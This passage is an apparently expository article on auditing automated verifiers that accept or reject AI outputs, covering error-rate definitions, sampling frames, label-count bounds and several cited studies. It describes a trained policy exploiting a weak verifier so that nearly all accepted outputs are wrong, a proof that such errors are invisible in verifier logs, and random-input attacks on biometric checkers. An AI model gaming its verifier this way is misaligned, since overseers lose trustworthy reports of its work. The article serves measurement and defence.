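# Auditing an automated verifier: random probes, adversarial probes and how many labels are needed

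## What a verifier audit measures

A verifier is an automated checker that accepts or rejects the outputs of an AI system. A suite of unit tests is a verifier for code, and an answer checker is one for mathematics. Where no mechanical test exists, a second language model often acts as the verifier. Verifiers accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones, and an audit estimates how often each error occurs. The auditor runs the verifier on probes, which are outputs with a trusted label of correct or incorrect, and compares each decision with the label. Labeling usually takes expert time, so audits tend to be small, and much of the subject concerns what conclusions a small audit can support.

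Suppose a company has a language model write a function that prints whether a given year is a leap year, and checks the function by running it on 2023, 2024 and 2028. The language model is the policy (the model whose outputs the verifier checks), and the three tests are the verifier. A function that checks only divisibility by four passes all three tests, though it is wrong about 2100. A correct function fails if it prints "Leap year" where the tests require "leap year". An engineer who reads both functions and records that the first is wrong and the second is correct has made two labelled probes. The engineer might have drawn them at random from the policy's outputs (random probes) or written them because the tests seemed likely to give the wrong result on them (adversarial probes). The company is the deployer, which relies on the verifier's decisions and pays the engineer.

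Besides checking finished work, deployers use verifiers to select outputs and train policies. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N outputs for one task and the verifier selects which to keep. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training adjusts the policy to produce more of what the verifier accepts.

### Four counts and the rates they give

Every output is correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible cases. The table below shows how many outputs fall into each case when a verifier checks 1,000 outputs, 200 of which are wrong, and accepts 5% of the wrong outputs and 95% of the correct ones.

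| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

The terms used from here on are all fractions of these counts:

- The **base error rate** is the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong before any checking: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The **accept rate** is the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts: 770 of 1,000, or 77%.
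- The **false-accept rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- The **false-reject rate** is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects: 40 of 800, also 5%.
- The **wrong share of accepted outputs** is 10 of 770, or 1.3%.

The false-accept rate and the wrong share of accepted outputs have the same numerator, the ten wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, but different denominators. The false-accept rate describes how the verifier treats wrong outputs, while the wrong share describes the outputs the deployer ends up with, so it also depends on the policy.

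On a harder set of tasks, the policy gets 800 of 1,000 outputs wrong. The same verifier, with its two error rates unchanged, accepts 40 of the wrong outputs and 190 of the 200 correct ones. Its accept rate falls to 23%, and 40 of the 230 accepted outputs, or 17.4%, are wrong.

| | Base error rate 20% | Base error rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
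| Accept rate | 77% | 23% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Correct share of rejected outputs | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Wrong and accepted, as a share of all outputs | 1% | 4% |

Two identities connect these numbers. Write *e* for the base error rate, *f* for the false-accept rate and *r* for the false-reject rate. Then:

accept rate = *f* × *e* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *e*)

wrong share of accepted outputs = (*f* × *e*) / accept rate

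The second identity is easier to use in the form of odds. The odds that an accepted output is wrong equal the odds that any output is wrong, *e* / (1 − *e*), multiplied by *f* / (1 − *r*). In the running example the multiplier is 5/95, or 1/19, so acceptance cuts the odds of error by a factor of 19 whatever the tasks are. For example, base odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 76, and 4 to 1 become 4 to 19. With this verifier, no more than 1% of accepted outputs will be wrong only if the base error rate is below about 16%.

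An audit needs to measure both the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of executable verifiers written by language models, found that 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers in one batch, depending on the condition, rejected every test case of their task. Those verifiers produced over 93% of all the false rejects.

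The accept rate is also a poor estimate of the policy's accuracy, although *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that researchers routinely report it as accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accept rate overstates accuracy when accuracy is below *f* / (*f* + *r*) and understates it above that point. With a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 10%, the crossing point is an accuracy of 75%. In the running example it is 50%, so a policy that is right 80% of the time gets an accept rate of 77%, and one that is right 20% of the time gets 23%.

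### One name for several fractions

Published audits use "false-accept rate" for at least three different fractions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit whose small, complete counts make the problem easy to see. The team built a collection of 4,707 false mathematical conjectures, each with its own Python verifier. For each conjecture, the policy being trained must produce a counterexample, which is an object that satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion. The verifier's decision is also the training reward. Because a language model wrote the verifiers, one author checked their decisions by judging 177 of the policy's outputs independently of the verifier.

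| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author judges correct | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Author judges wrong | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

The paper gives a false-accept rate of 2.0%, or 2 of the 101 outputs that the verifier accepted. In the terms defined above, this is the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. The distinction is easy to miss because the verifier accepted 101 outputs and rejected 76, and the sample happens to contain 101 correct outputs and 76 wrong ones.

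Two errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely. For 2 errors in 101 accepted outputs, the exact 95% interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from the binomial distribution) runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. It excludes every true rate at which the probability of two or more errors, or of two or fewer, would be below 2.5%. The audit is therefore compatible with anything from about one accepted output in 400 being wrong to one in 14. Even this range assumes that the 101 outputs are independent draws.

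Calculating the false-accept rate from this table requires weighting accepted and rejected outputs by how often each occurs in the policy's output. Dividing by the 76 wrong outputs gives 2.6%, which is right only if the sample already has those proportions, and it probably does not. Accepted outputs make up 57% of the sample, but on the test set the verifier accepted roughly 34%, 46% and 49% of outputs from the three audited training configurations, or about 45% when weighted by the audit's mix. If the verifier accepts 45 of 100 outputs, the audited rates imply that 0.9 of the accepted outputs (2.0%) and 53.6 of the 55 rejected ones are wrong. The false-accept rate is then 0.9 of 54.4, or about 1.6%. The three estimates (2.0%, 2.6% and 1.6%) are close only because this policy is right about half the time.

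In the four disagreements, the verifier accepted two wrong outputs and rejected two correct ones. One of the accepted outputs did not violate the conclusion, and the other contained a malformed algebraic field. One of the rejected outputs used a Python name exactly as the task description had shown it, but the verifier required a longer form. The other correctly answered that no counterexample exists, since the conjecture was true. Zouak and colleagues trace none of the four to a faulty verifier module, but the reward was still wrong in each case, which is what matters to someone who relies on the decisions. They also acknowledge that, with a single annotator, they cannot measure how often a second one would have disagreed.

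The choice of denominator matters much more when verifiers differ in how much they accept. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six verifiers for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. In its main pool of 364 kernels with a settled label, 268 were wrong. The paper defines both fractions clearly, but it calls the wrong share of accepted outputs the "false-accept rate" and the share of wrong outputs accepted the "miss rate". One verifier, CUDA-Agent, accepted 214 kernels, of which 120 were wrong. Another, KernelGYM, accepted 329, of which 233 were wrong. The wrong share of accepted kernels was therefore 56.1% for CUDA-Agent and 70.8% for KernelGYM. The gap is much wider for the share of wrong kernels accepted, which was 44.8% for CUDA-Agent and 86.9% for KernelGYM. CUDA-Agent rejected more than half of the wrong kernels, while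 KernelGYM rejected about one in eight. These levels deserve some caution because the labels came from an automated procedure with a strict reading of the task rules. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library calls, put the wrong share of accepted kernels at 44% to 52% across the six verifiers.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier for reconstructed scientific software on 200 outputs, of which human judges found 100 correct and 100 wrong. The verifier accepted 2 of the wrong outputs and rejected 2 of the correct ones. Its false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, was therefore 2.0%. Because the set was balanced, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong was also 2.0%. In use, the outputs are not balanced. The policy in the same paper passed 22.8% of tasks on its first attempt.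 If the verifier's error rates were 2% in both directions on the policy's own outputs, an accept rate of 22.8% would imply a base error rate of about 78%, and about 6.9% of accepted outputs would be wrong, more than three times the share in the balanced set. The 2% rates may not hold for the policy's outputs, since the auditors made the wrong outputs in their test by altering valid ones.

The same confusion occurs on the rejecting side. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 outputs that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, and two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. Typically the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer in a different notation or with words around it. The 38.5% is a share of rejected outputs, but the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025),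 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe the number accurately in their text, but their diagram labels it a false-negative rate, which they define as the share of correct outputs that are rejected. These two shares can differ widely. In the running example with a base error rate of 20%, 17.4% of rejected outputs are correct, while the false-reject rate is 5%.

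A third usage appears in *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), a paper on robots that measure parts, which defines the false-accept probability as the share of all inspections that end in a wrong pass. This equals the false-accept rate times the base error rate, so it can be low merely because most parts are good. Terms from medical testing are safer because their denominators are fixed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for example, sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts.

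### Why the verifier's own decisions are not enough

A deployer usually has far more verifier decisions than labels, but no number of unlabelled decisions is enough to determine the verifier's error rates. The decisions give a very precise accept rate, which leaves the first identity above as one equation with three unknowns. An accept rate of 77% fits the running example at a base error rate of 20%, a perfect verifier with a policy that is wrong 23% of the time, and a policy that is always wrong with a verifier that accepts 77% of its outputs.

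Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, under three premises, a richer log does not help, even if it shows how the policy changed during training. The first premise is that the verifier, the distribution of prompts and the facts about which outputs are correct all stay fixed. The second is that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so only the accepted outputs are in doubt. The third is that neither the training procedure nor the person monitoring it receives any information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions. The result holds even if the log contains every prompt, output and decision, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

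The proof compares two possible worlds, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. Suppose training starts in both worlds from the same policy and uses the same random choices. The policy then receives the same prompt and produces the same output in both. The verifier makes the same decision, because its decision depends on the output and not on whether the output is correct. Training therefore makes the same update, so the policies are still identical at the next step. By induction, the two logs agree at every step. Averaged over the random choices, the log has the same distribution in both worlds. Any alarm computed from the log must then go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however many decisions are logged. In the leap-year example, the log lists the divisible-by-four function as accepted, and it would be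 identical if 2100 were a leap year.

Knowing that a verifier has accepted some wrong outputs does not help identify which ones are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts the same mix of correct and wrong outputs in two cases, but every output that is correct in one case is wrong in the other. Both cases produce the same log, so any prediction a monitor makes from the log about a particular accepted output is right in one case and wrong in the other. The monitor's error probabilities in the two cases therefore add up to one, and at least one of them must be at least one half.

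Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model against a deliberately weak verifier. The task was to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% of outputs were correct. Someone who watched the accept rate would have seen steady improvement, even though about 98% of the accepted outputs were wrong. Because the hint encourages this failure, the experiment provides no evidence about how often it happens elsewhere. It does show that a verifier can accept nearly every output when few are correct, and that its decisions alone may not reveal the problem.

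These results show that no monitor can be reliable in every world that fits the verifier's decisions. A monitor may still do well on a particular task, and it matters which of the results' premises fails.

Allowing false rejects still leaves the monitor without a guarantee. It adds possible worlds, but the indistinguishable pairs from the proofs are still among them. If anything, the deployer is worse off, because the rejected outputs are now in doubt too.

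Knowledge of the task can rule out some possibilities about which accepted outputs are correct, even without labels. Suppose the verifier has accepted two leap-year functions that disagree about 2100. They cannot both be right, so the deployer knows that at least one accepted output is wrong, though someone has to check the calendar rules to find out which. Monitors that analyze the content of outputs rely on the same kind of knowledge, and they are only as good as their assumptions about what a wrong output looks like.

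The argument also changes if the verifier changes or the deployer adds a second one. If neither verifier ever rejects a correct output, any output that one accepts and the other rejects must be wrong, so comparing them can find errors without labels. But if either verifier can reject correct outputs, a disagreement shows only that one of them has made a mistake. The comparison also misses any errors that both verifiers share.

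A label supplies the missing information by ruling out every world inconsistent with it. Labelling the divisible-by-four function as wrong rules out the world in which all accepted outputs are correct. But this settles only that function's status, and the unlabelled accepted outputs remain as uncertain as before. Estimating a rate for millions of unlabelled outputs from a few hundred labels also requires knowing how the probes were chosen.

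## Which outputs the probes are drawn from

A suite of unit tests gives the same result every time it runs on the same function, so its error rate depends on how often each kind of wrong function turns up. The leap-year tests accept the divisible-by-four function, but they reject one that prints "leap year" for every input. If 10% of the wrong functions are of the first kind and 90% are of the second, the false-accept rate is 10%. If the proportions are reversed, it is 90%.

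An auditor draws probes from a population of outputs called the sampling frame. The false-accept rate is an average over the kinds of wrong output in that frame, weighted by how common each kind is. A claim that someone tested a verifier on "random outputs" is therefore ambiguous unless they name the frame.

### Four common frames

| Frame | How the auditor draws a probe | What the rate describes |
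|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers | From a fixed set of labelled outputs | The verifier on that set |
| Uniformly random inputs | With every possible input equally likely | How much of the input space the verifier accepts |
| Outputs of the current policy | By running the policy on stated prompts | This version of the policy on those prompts |
| Live traffic | From a log of outputs produced for users | The period and the users in the log |

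A benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers because they all judge the same answers, so any difference in scores comes from the verifiers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, ran a rule-based mathematics checker and 13 model-based verifiers on the same 168 instances. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of error rates in use, however, because a policy may produce different kinds of answers, or the same kinds in different proportions.

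*ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for testing AI agents, tested one verifier on outputs from two sources. The team first derived test cases from the reference solutions to its tasks. It then ran agents built on various models and had people label 450 of the resulting action records. Of the records the verifier accepted, 1% were wrong, compared with 47% for a simpler verifier that gave a language model all the actions and criteria in a single prompt. Both figures are for a mix of agents, so a deployer who runs only one of them may see different error rates.

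Zouak and colleagues audited verifiers for mathematical counterexamples. They started with hand-written unit tests of the verifier code, then abandoned them because the verifiers relied on shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but correct on the cases that arise. Instead, they judged the verifiers' decisions on the policy's real outputs.

Live traffic is the sampling frame closest to what most deployers want to know about. It differs from the policy's outputs on test prompts because users send different prompts, and because a rejected output may trigger a retry that also enters the log. The log covers only past traffic, so an audit of March's log describes April only if the users, the prompts and the policy stay much the same.

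### Uniformly random inputs

The false-accept rate measured for a biometric login system can depend heavily on the frame the probes are drawn from. Such a system is a verifier that accepts or rejects a face image or a voice recording as belonging to the account's owner. Developers usually estimate its false-accept rate by submitting samples from other people. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, measured how often these systems accept random inputs. They rebuilt systems for face, voice, gait and touchscreen swipes, using four types of classifier for each, and trained a separate model for every user. They then gave each model a million vectors of uniformly random numbers in place of the features it would normally receive.

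| System | Other people's samples accepted | Random vectors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Face, random forest | 3% | 78% |
| Face, linear classifier | 5% | 15% |
| Touch, linear classifier | 32.5% | 49% |
| Gait, random forest | 9% | 3% |
| Voice, random forest | 4% | 1% |

Of the 16 systems, 9 accepted random vectors more often than other people's samples and 7 accepted them less often, so no fixed correction converts one acceptance rate into the other. An attacker who submits random vectors to the face system in the first row needs 1.3 attempts on average to be accepted.

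A system with a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose all the owner's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier that splits the range at 0.5 makes no mistakes on people, yet it accepts half of all random numbers. Real systems have many more features (512 for faces), and people's samples occupy a very small part of the space. Training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on the training samples, so it can accept or reject the rest of the space without penalty.

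Zhao and colleagues then added random noise vectors, labelled as impostors, to the training data. The share of random vectors that the face random forest accepted fell from 78% to zero, while the share of other people's samples it accepted stayed at 3%. An audit using only other people's samples would therefore have missed both the weakness and the repair.

Describing probes as "uniformly random" is incomplete without naming the space they are drawn from. When Zhao and colleagues submitted images with random pixels instead of random feature vectors, the original face random forest accepted 2% of them. Random raw inputs are seldom useful for testing verifiers of code or mathematics, because a random string of characters is almost never a program or a proof. They matter mainly where an outsider can submit anything.

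### A pooled rate is a weighted average

Many audits combine probes from several sources and report one rate. The KernelAudit study by Li and colleagues tested six verifiers for GPU kernels, using 716 kernels from seven collections. The two largest collections, CUDA-L1 and AI-CUDA-Engineer, contain kernels that earlier AI systems generated. Another contains 60 control kernels that deliberately break the task rules by handing the main computation to a vendor's library. Across all seven collections, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted and labelled kernels failed the audit, depending on the verifier.

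The table gives the counts behind that range for three of the verifiers. Each cell shows how many of the accepted kernels failed.

| Corpus | CUDA-Agent | KernelGYM | MusaCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 23 of 23 | 136 of 138 | 39 of 39 |
| AI-CUDA-Engineer | 97 of 191 | 97 of 191 | 98 of 192 |
| KernelBenchX | 17 of 32 | 23 of 40 | 16 of 32 |
| TritonBench-G, the study's own references | 8 of 40 | 15 of 49 | 12 of 46 |
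| TritonBench-G, original references | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Constructed controls | 55 of 59 | 56 of 60 | 1 of 3 |
| Handwritten kernels | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| All seven | 203 of 360 (56.4%) | 330 of 493 (66.9%) | 169 of 327 (51.7%) |
| Without controls and handwritten kernels | 146 of 294 (49.7%) | 272 of 426 (63.8%) | 166 of 317 (52.4%) |

Each pooled rate is the average of the corpus rates, weighted by the number of labelled kernels the verifier accepted from each corpus. For CUDA-Agent, 191 of the 360 accepted kernels come from AI-CUDA-Engineer, so that corpus's 51% rate gets a weight of 53%. The controls' 93% rate gets a weight of 16%.

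The controls also change which verifier looks best. MusaCoder has the lowest wrong share across all seven corpora, but CUDA-Agent has the lowest without the controls and the handwritten kernels. MusaCoder scans for the kind of library call that the controls contain, and it accepted only one of the 56 controls that failed the audit. The size of the advantage this gives it depends on how many controls the researchers chose to build.

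Weights also explain the earlier gap between the wrong shares of CUDA-Agent (56.1%) and KernelGYM (70.8%), which were measured on the two main corpora together. Within each corpus, the two verifiers have almost the same wrong share (100% and 99% on CUDA-L1, and 51% for both on AI-CUDA-Engineer). KernelGYM's combined share is higher because it accepted 138 kernels from CUDA-L1, where nearly every labelled kernel was wrong, while CUDA-Agent accepted only 23. CUDA-Agent's low count is a real strength, since it rejected 125 of the 148 wrong kernels in that corpus.

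The range of 51.7% to 66.9% thus describes only the kernels that each verifier accepted from this collection and that the audit could label. The audit left 147 of the 716 kernels unresolved, 91 of them from CUDA-L1. Li and colleagues state that their results do not generalise to populations of kernel generators. A deployer whose kernels resembled AI-CUDA-Engineer's would expect about half of the accepted ones to fail under the study's rules, whichever of the six verifiers it used. For kernels like those in the larger TritonBench-G set, the figure would be 20% to 31%. A deployer that knows the mix of its outputs can reweight the corpus results to match, as stratified estimators do.

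### An audit score that falls because the policy improves

Drawing probes from the current policy avoids borrowed weights, but the sampling frame then changes whenever training changes the policy. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, analyse a case in which this change makes a sound verifier look faulty.

In this setting, an output succeeds only if it meets two requirements, F and M, and a component verifier scores how well it meets F. In one experiment, a language model designs rocket engines. A design meets F if it can be 3D-printed and fits the available space, and it meets M if its mass is close to a target. The auditor draws designs from the current policy and checks whether the component verifier's scores separate overall successes from failures.

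The usual measure of separation is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn success gets a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores unrelated to success give 0.5.

Some failures violate F (F-failures), and the rest satisfy F but violate M (M-only failures). Let *q* be the M-only share of all failures. Write A_own for the AUC when successes are compared with F-failures alone, and A_cross for the AUC when they are compared with M-only failures alone. A randomly drawn failure is an F-failure with probability 1 − *q* and an M-only failure with probability *q*, so the overall AUC is:

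A = (1 − *q*) × A_own + *q* × A_cross

A perfect component verifier gives 1 to every output that satisfies F and 0 to all others. It ranks each success above each F-failure, so A_own is 1. A success and an M-only failure both satisfy F, so they always tie and A_cross is 0.5. The formula then reduces to A = 1 − *q*/2. As the policy learns to satisfy F, F-failures become rare, *q* approaches 1 and the perfect verifier's A approaches 0.5.

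| Engine-design policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that satisfy F | 26% | 87% |
| Designs that satisfy F and M | 2.6% | 13.4% |
| M-only share of failures, *q* | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Perfect component verifier, overall AUC | 0.833 | 0.515 |
| Learned component verifier, overall AUC | 0.802 | 0.532 |
| Learned component verifier, A_own | 0.951 | 0.966 |

Training made the policy about five times as successful, while the perfect verifier's audit score fell almost to chance. The learned verifier's score also fell sharply, although it separated successes from F-failures about as well as before. On grade-school mathematics problems, where F required the answer to appear in a box, a perfect format checker's score also fell, from 0.922 to 0.519, as the policy learned to use the box.

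The overall AUC does not determine A_own, even when *q* is known. After training, the learned verifier's AUC of 0.532 at *q* = 0.97 is consistent with a useless component verifier (A_own = 0) if A_cross is 0.548, and with a perfect one (A_own = 1) if A_cross is 0.518. In general, any value of A_own from 0 to 1 is possible when *q* is at least as large as both the overall AUC, A, and 1 − A.

The worse of two verifiers can also score higher in the audit. After training, the learned verifier scored 0.532 and the perfect one 0.515, because the scores the learned verifier assigned happened to carry a little information about M. If one verifier is better on F-failures by Δ_own and another is better on M-only failures by Δ_cross, the second scores higher once *q* exceeds Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross). Here the differences are 0.034 and 0.019, so the threshold is *q* = 0.64.

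These results apply to audits that compare a component's scores with overall success. An auditor avoids the problem by using trusted labels for F and testing the verifier on a set that includes enough F-failures.

### Retraining the verifier on what the policy now produces

A team that sees the score fall may collect fresh outputs from the policy and retrain the verifier on them. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this approach on policies that write small programs for finding heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. To satisfy F, a program had to be valid and stay within limits on delay, computation and memory. To satisfy M, it had to detect heartbeats accurately enough. The policies were two small language models, Llama and Phi, and the component verifiers were neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees. Before retraining, every component verifier separated programs that satisfied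 F from those that didn't with an AUC of 1.000.

After training the policies, the experimenters refreshed the verifiers in three ways: with labels of overall success, with correct labels for F, and with correct labels for F plus an equal number of outputs from the untrained policy. They refreshed on outputs for half of the test patients and evaluated on the other half, over ten random splits. The table shows the average changes. The audit score compares the verifier's scores with overall success on the trained policies' outputs, and the F-AUC measures how well the verifier separates F from not-F on the untrained policy's outputs.

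| Policy and verifier type | Audit score, success labels | F-AUC, success labels | F-AUC, F labels | F-AUC, F labels plus earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trees | −0.050 | −0.433 | −0.235 | 0.000 |
| Llama, neural network | +0.105 | −0.117 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, trees | −0.012 | −0.481 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Phi, neural network | +0.042 | −0.091 | −0.006 | 0.000 |

Refreshing with success labels made the verifier worse in all four settings. It also made the verifier worse on outputs from a third model, Gemma, where the F-AUC fell by 0.29 to 0.51. When the refreshed verifier screened 16 candidate programs for each task, the share of selected programs that broke the resource limits rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

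Correct labels for F prevented most of the loss, except when the Llama policy was combined with decision trees. The trained policy's outputs contained too few F-failures to keep that verifier accurate. Adding outputs from the untrained policy supplied the missing failures and preserved the F-AUC in every case.

Cieślak and Łubiński recorded six predictions before the run, three of them informed by a pilot, and five held. They wrongly predicted that refreshing with success labels would raise the audit score by at least 0.05 for both types of verifier on Phi's outputs. The actual changes were +0.042 and −0.012. The refresh made the verifiers worse, and it did not reliably improve the audit score that would have prompted it, which rose in two of the four settings and fell in the other two.

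The evidence comes from small verifiers and a resource limit that a program can check exactly. The study did not include refreshing a large language model acting as judge, and its ten splits overlap, so they do not count as ten replications. But a test on Reddit comments suggests that the need for F-failures extends to text. For a verifier trained with only eight F-failures, adding 80 randomly chosen examples raised F-AUC from 0.545 to 0.550, while adding 80 F-failures raised it to 0.606. A random sample would have needed about 1,430 comments to contain 80 F-failures.

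### How many labels a direct audit needs

An auditor can estimate A_own by labelling the cause of each failure instead of inferring it from the overall AUC. The auditor draws *m* failures at random from the policy's outputs, records which ones violate F, and, for each of those, calculates the fraction of successes that the component verifier scores higher. The average of these fractions estimates A_own. Only about *m*(1 − *q*) of the labels contribute to the estimate, because the other failures are M-only.

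Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the estimate is within ε of A_own with probability at least 1 − δ if:

*m*(1 − *q*) ≥ max{8 log(2/δ), log(4/δ)/ε²}

The logarithms are natural. The first term makes it unlikely that the sample contains fewer than half the expected number of F-failures. The second comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded values is far from its expected value, to a sample of half the expected number of F-failures. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the terms are 29.5 and 438.2, so the second applies.

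| M-only share of failures, *q* | Failures to label |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 880 |
| 0.95 | about 8,760 |
| 0.97 | about 14,600 |

The auditor must also find these failures. If the policy is wrong 20% of the time, the auditor needs about 43,800 outputs with known outcomes to collect 8,760 failures.

The bound is cautious because it holds for any distribution of scores. Cieślak and Łubiński also prove that no method can give the same guarantee in every case with fewer than about 134 labelled failures at *q* = 0.95. In their simulations with the ECG data, 400 labels at that *q* gave a typical error of about 0.05, which makes an error above 0.1 uncommon. However, both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *q*), so halving the share of F-failures doubles the number of labels. At *q* = 0.99, about 35% of simulated audits with 100 labels contained no F-failures and so could not produce an estimate.

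### Controlled mixtures

The alternative is to set *q* by design. An auditor keeps a stock of each kind of failure, with F-failures saved from an earlier policy if necessary, and builds two test sets with known M-only shares *q*₁ and *q*₂. Measuring the overall AUC on each set gives two equations with two unknowns, whose solution is:

A_own = (*q*₂A₁ − *q*₁A₂) / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)

Suppose the AUC is 0.82 on a set with *q*₁ = 0.2 and 0.58 on a set with *q*₂ = 0.8. Then A_own is (0.656 − 0.116) / 0.6, or 0.9. The calculation does not use the deployed policy's *q*, so the audit does not get harder as the policy improves. The shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ should be far apart, because the formula divides by their difference. If each AUC is off by up to 0.02, the result can be off by as much as 0.033 with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and by as much as 0.2 with shares of 0.45 and 0.55.

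An auditor who has already sorted the failures by cause can also compute A_own directly from the F-failures. Both methods require the auditor to keep a supply of F-failures.

Controlled mixtures give a biased answer if the verifier's behaviour on either kind of failure differs between the two mixtures. Two versions of the policy should therefore not be used as the two mixtures. Suppose *q* is 0.6 for the older version and 0.7 for the newer, A_own is 0.9 for both, and A_cross rises from 0.50 to 0.55 because the newer policy's M-only failures are easier to spot. The overall AUCs are then 0.66 and 0.655, and the formula estimates A_own as 0.69 instead of 0.9, an error that more labels would not reduce.

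Saved failures have a related weakness, because they only test the verifier on the earlier policy's F-failures, and a new policy may violate F in ways that are harder for the verifier to detect. In one of the engine experiments, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 when the design requirements went beyond the range used in training.

### Whether probes should always come from the current policy

Drawing probes from the current policy makes sense because its outputs are the ones the deployer is about to rely on, and each kind of mistake appears among them about as often as it does in use. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, notes that a verifier can agree with people on ordinary robot behaviour and still fail on the behaviour that training drives the policy toward. A fixed benchmark can miss these errors, and training may make them more common.

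Audits also go out of date quickly. Cieślak and Łubiński tested how well the first policy's audit score predicted the second's in 57 pairs of policies. The average error was 0.26 when they assumed the score had stayed the same, and 0.03 when they updated only *q* in the mixture formula and set A_cross to 0.5. In one training run, *q* rose from 0.34 to 0.95 within the first 250 steps.

The rule fails when the policy no longer makes an error that the verifier must still catch. In the ECG experiments, each policy wrote 16 programs per task, and the auditor could compare scores on tasks with at least one success and one failure. Before training, 13% of these tasks for Llama and 36% for Phi had no F-failure. After training, the share was 100% in all four Llama runs that could be evaluated and 64% to 72% in the six comparable Phi runs. Drawing more random probes from those Llama tasks would not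 have produced an F-failure to test.

This gap doesn't affect an estimate of how many wrong outputs are getting through today, because errors the policy never makes don't add to that number, so the current policy is still the right one to sample from. The gap matters when the deployer plans to update the policy, accept new kinds of prompt, retrain the verifier or use it with another model. Any of these changes can bring the old errors back, so the audit also needs failures saved from earlier policies or made on purpose, with their results reported separately from the current rate. The refreshed ECG verifiers, for example, had lost much of their ability to recognise F-failures from Gemma, and no output from the trained Llama policy on those tasks could have revealed the loss.

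## How many random probes are enough

The number of probes an audit needs depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the false-accept rate, show that it is below a limit, or find out which of two verifiers has the lower rate. The examples below count only wrong outputs, because a correct output can't reveal a false accept.

| Goal | Example | Wrong outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate | A true rate of 5%, to within 2 percentage points | 457 |
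| Show that a rate is below a limit | Below 1%, with no errors observed | 299 |
| Compare two verifiers | 1% against 0.5%, on separate samples | 3,679 for each |

### The binomial model

Suppose an auditor draws *n* wrong outputs at random and the verifier accepts *k* of them. If the false-accept rate is *f*, any particular sequence of *k* acceptances and *n* − *k* rejections has probability *f*^*k* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *k*). Multiplying by C(*n*, *k*), the number of such sequences, gives the binomial distribution:

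P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) × *f*^*k* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *k*)

With 100 probes and a true error rate of 1%, the auditor sees no errors 37% of the time, one error 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

The formula assumes that the probes are independent draws from the sampling frame, that their labels are correct, and that the auditor chose *n* before seeing any results. The verifier itself can be deterministic. With a unit-test suite, all the randomness comes from which functions the auditor draws, so running the suite twice on one function adds no information.

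### Intervals for rare errors

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, treats the observed rate *k*/*n* as normally distributed. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *k*/*n*, with the standard error estimated as the square root of (*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*)/*n*. The table compares it with two alternatives for 100 probes, all at 95% confidence.

| Errors in 100 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
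|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
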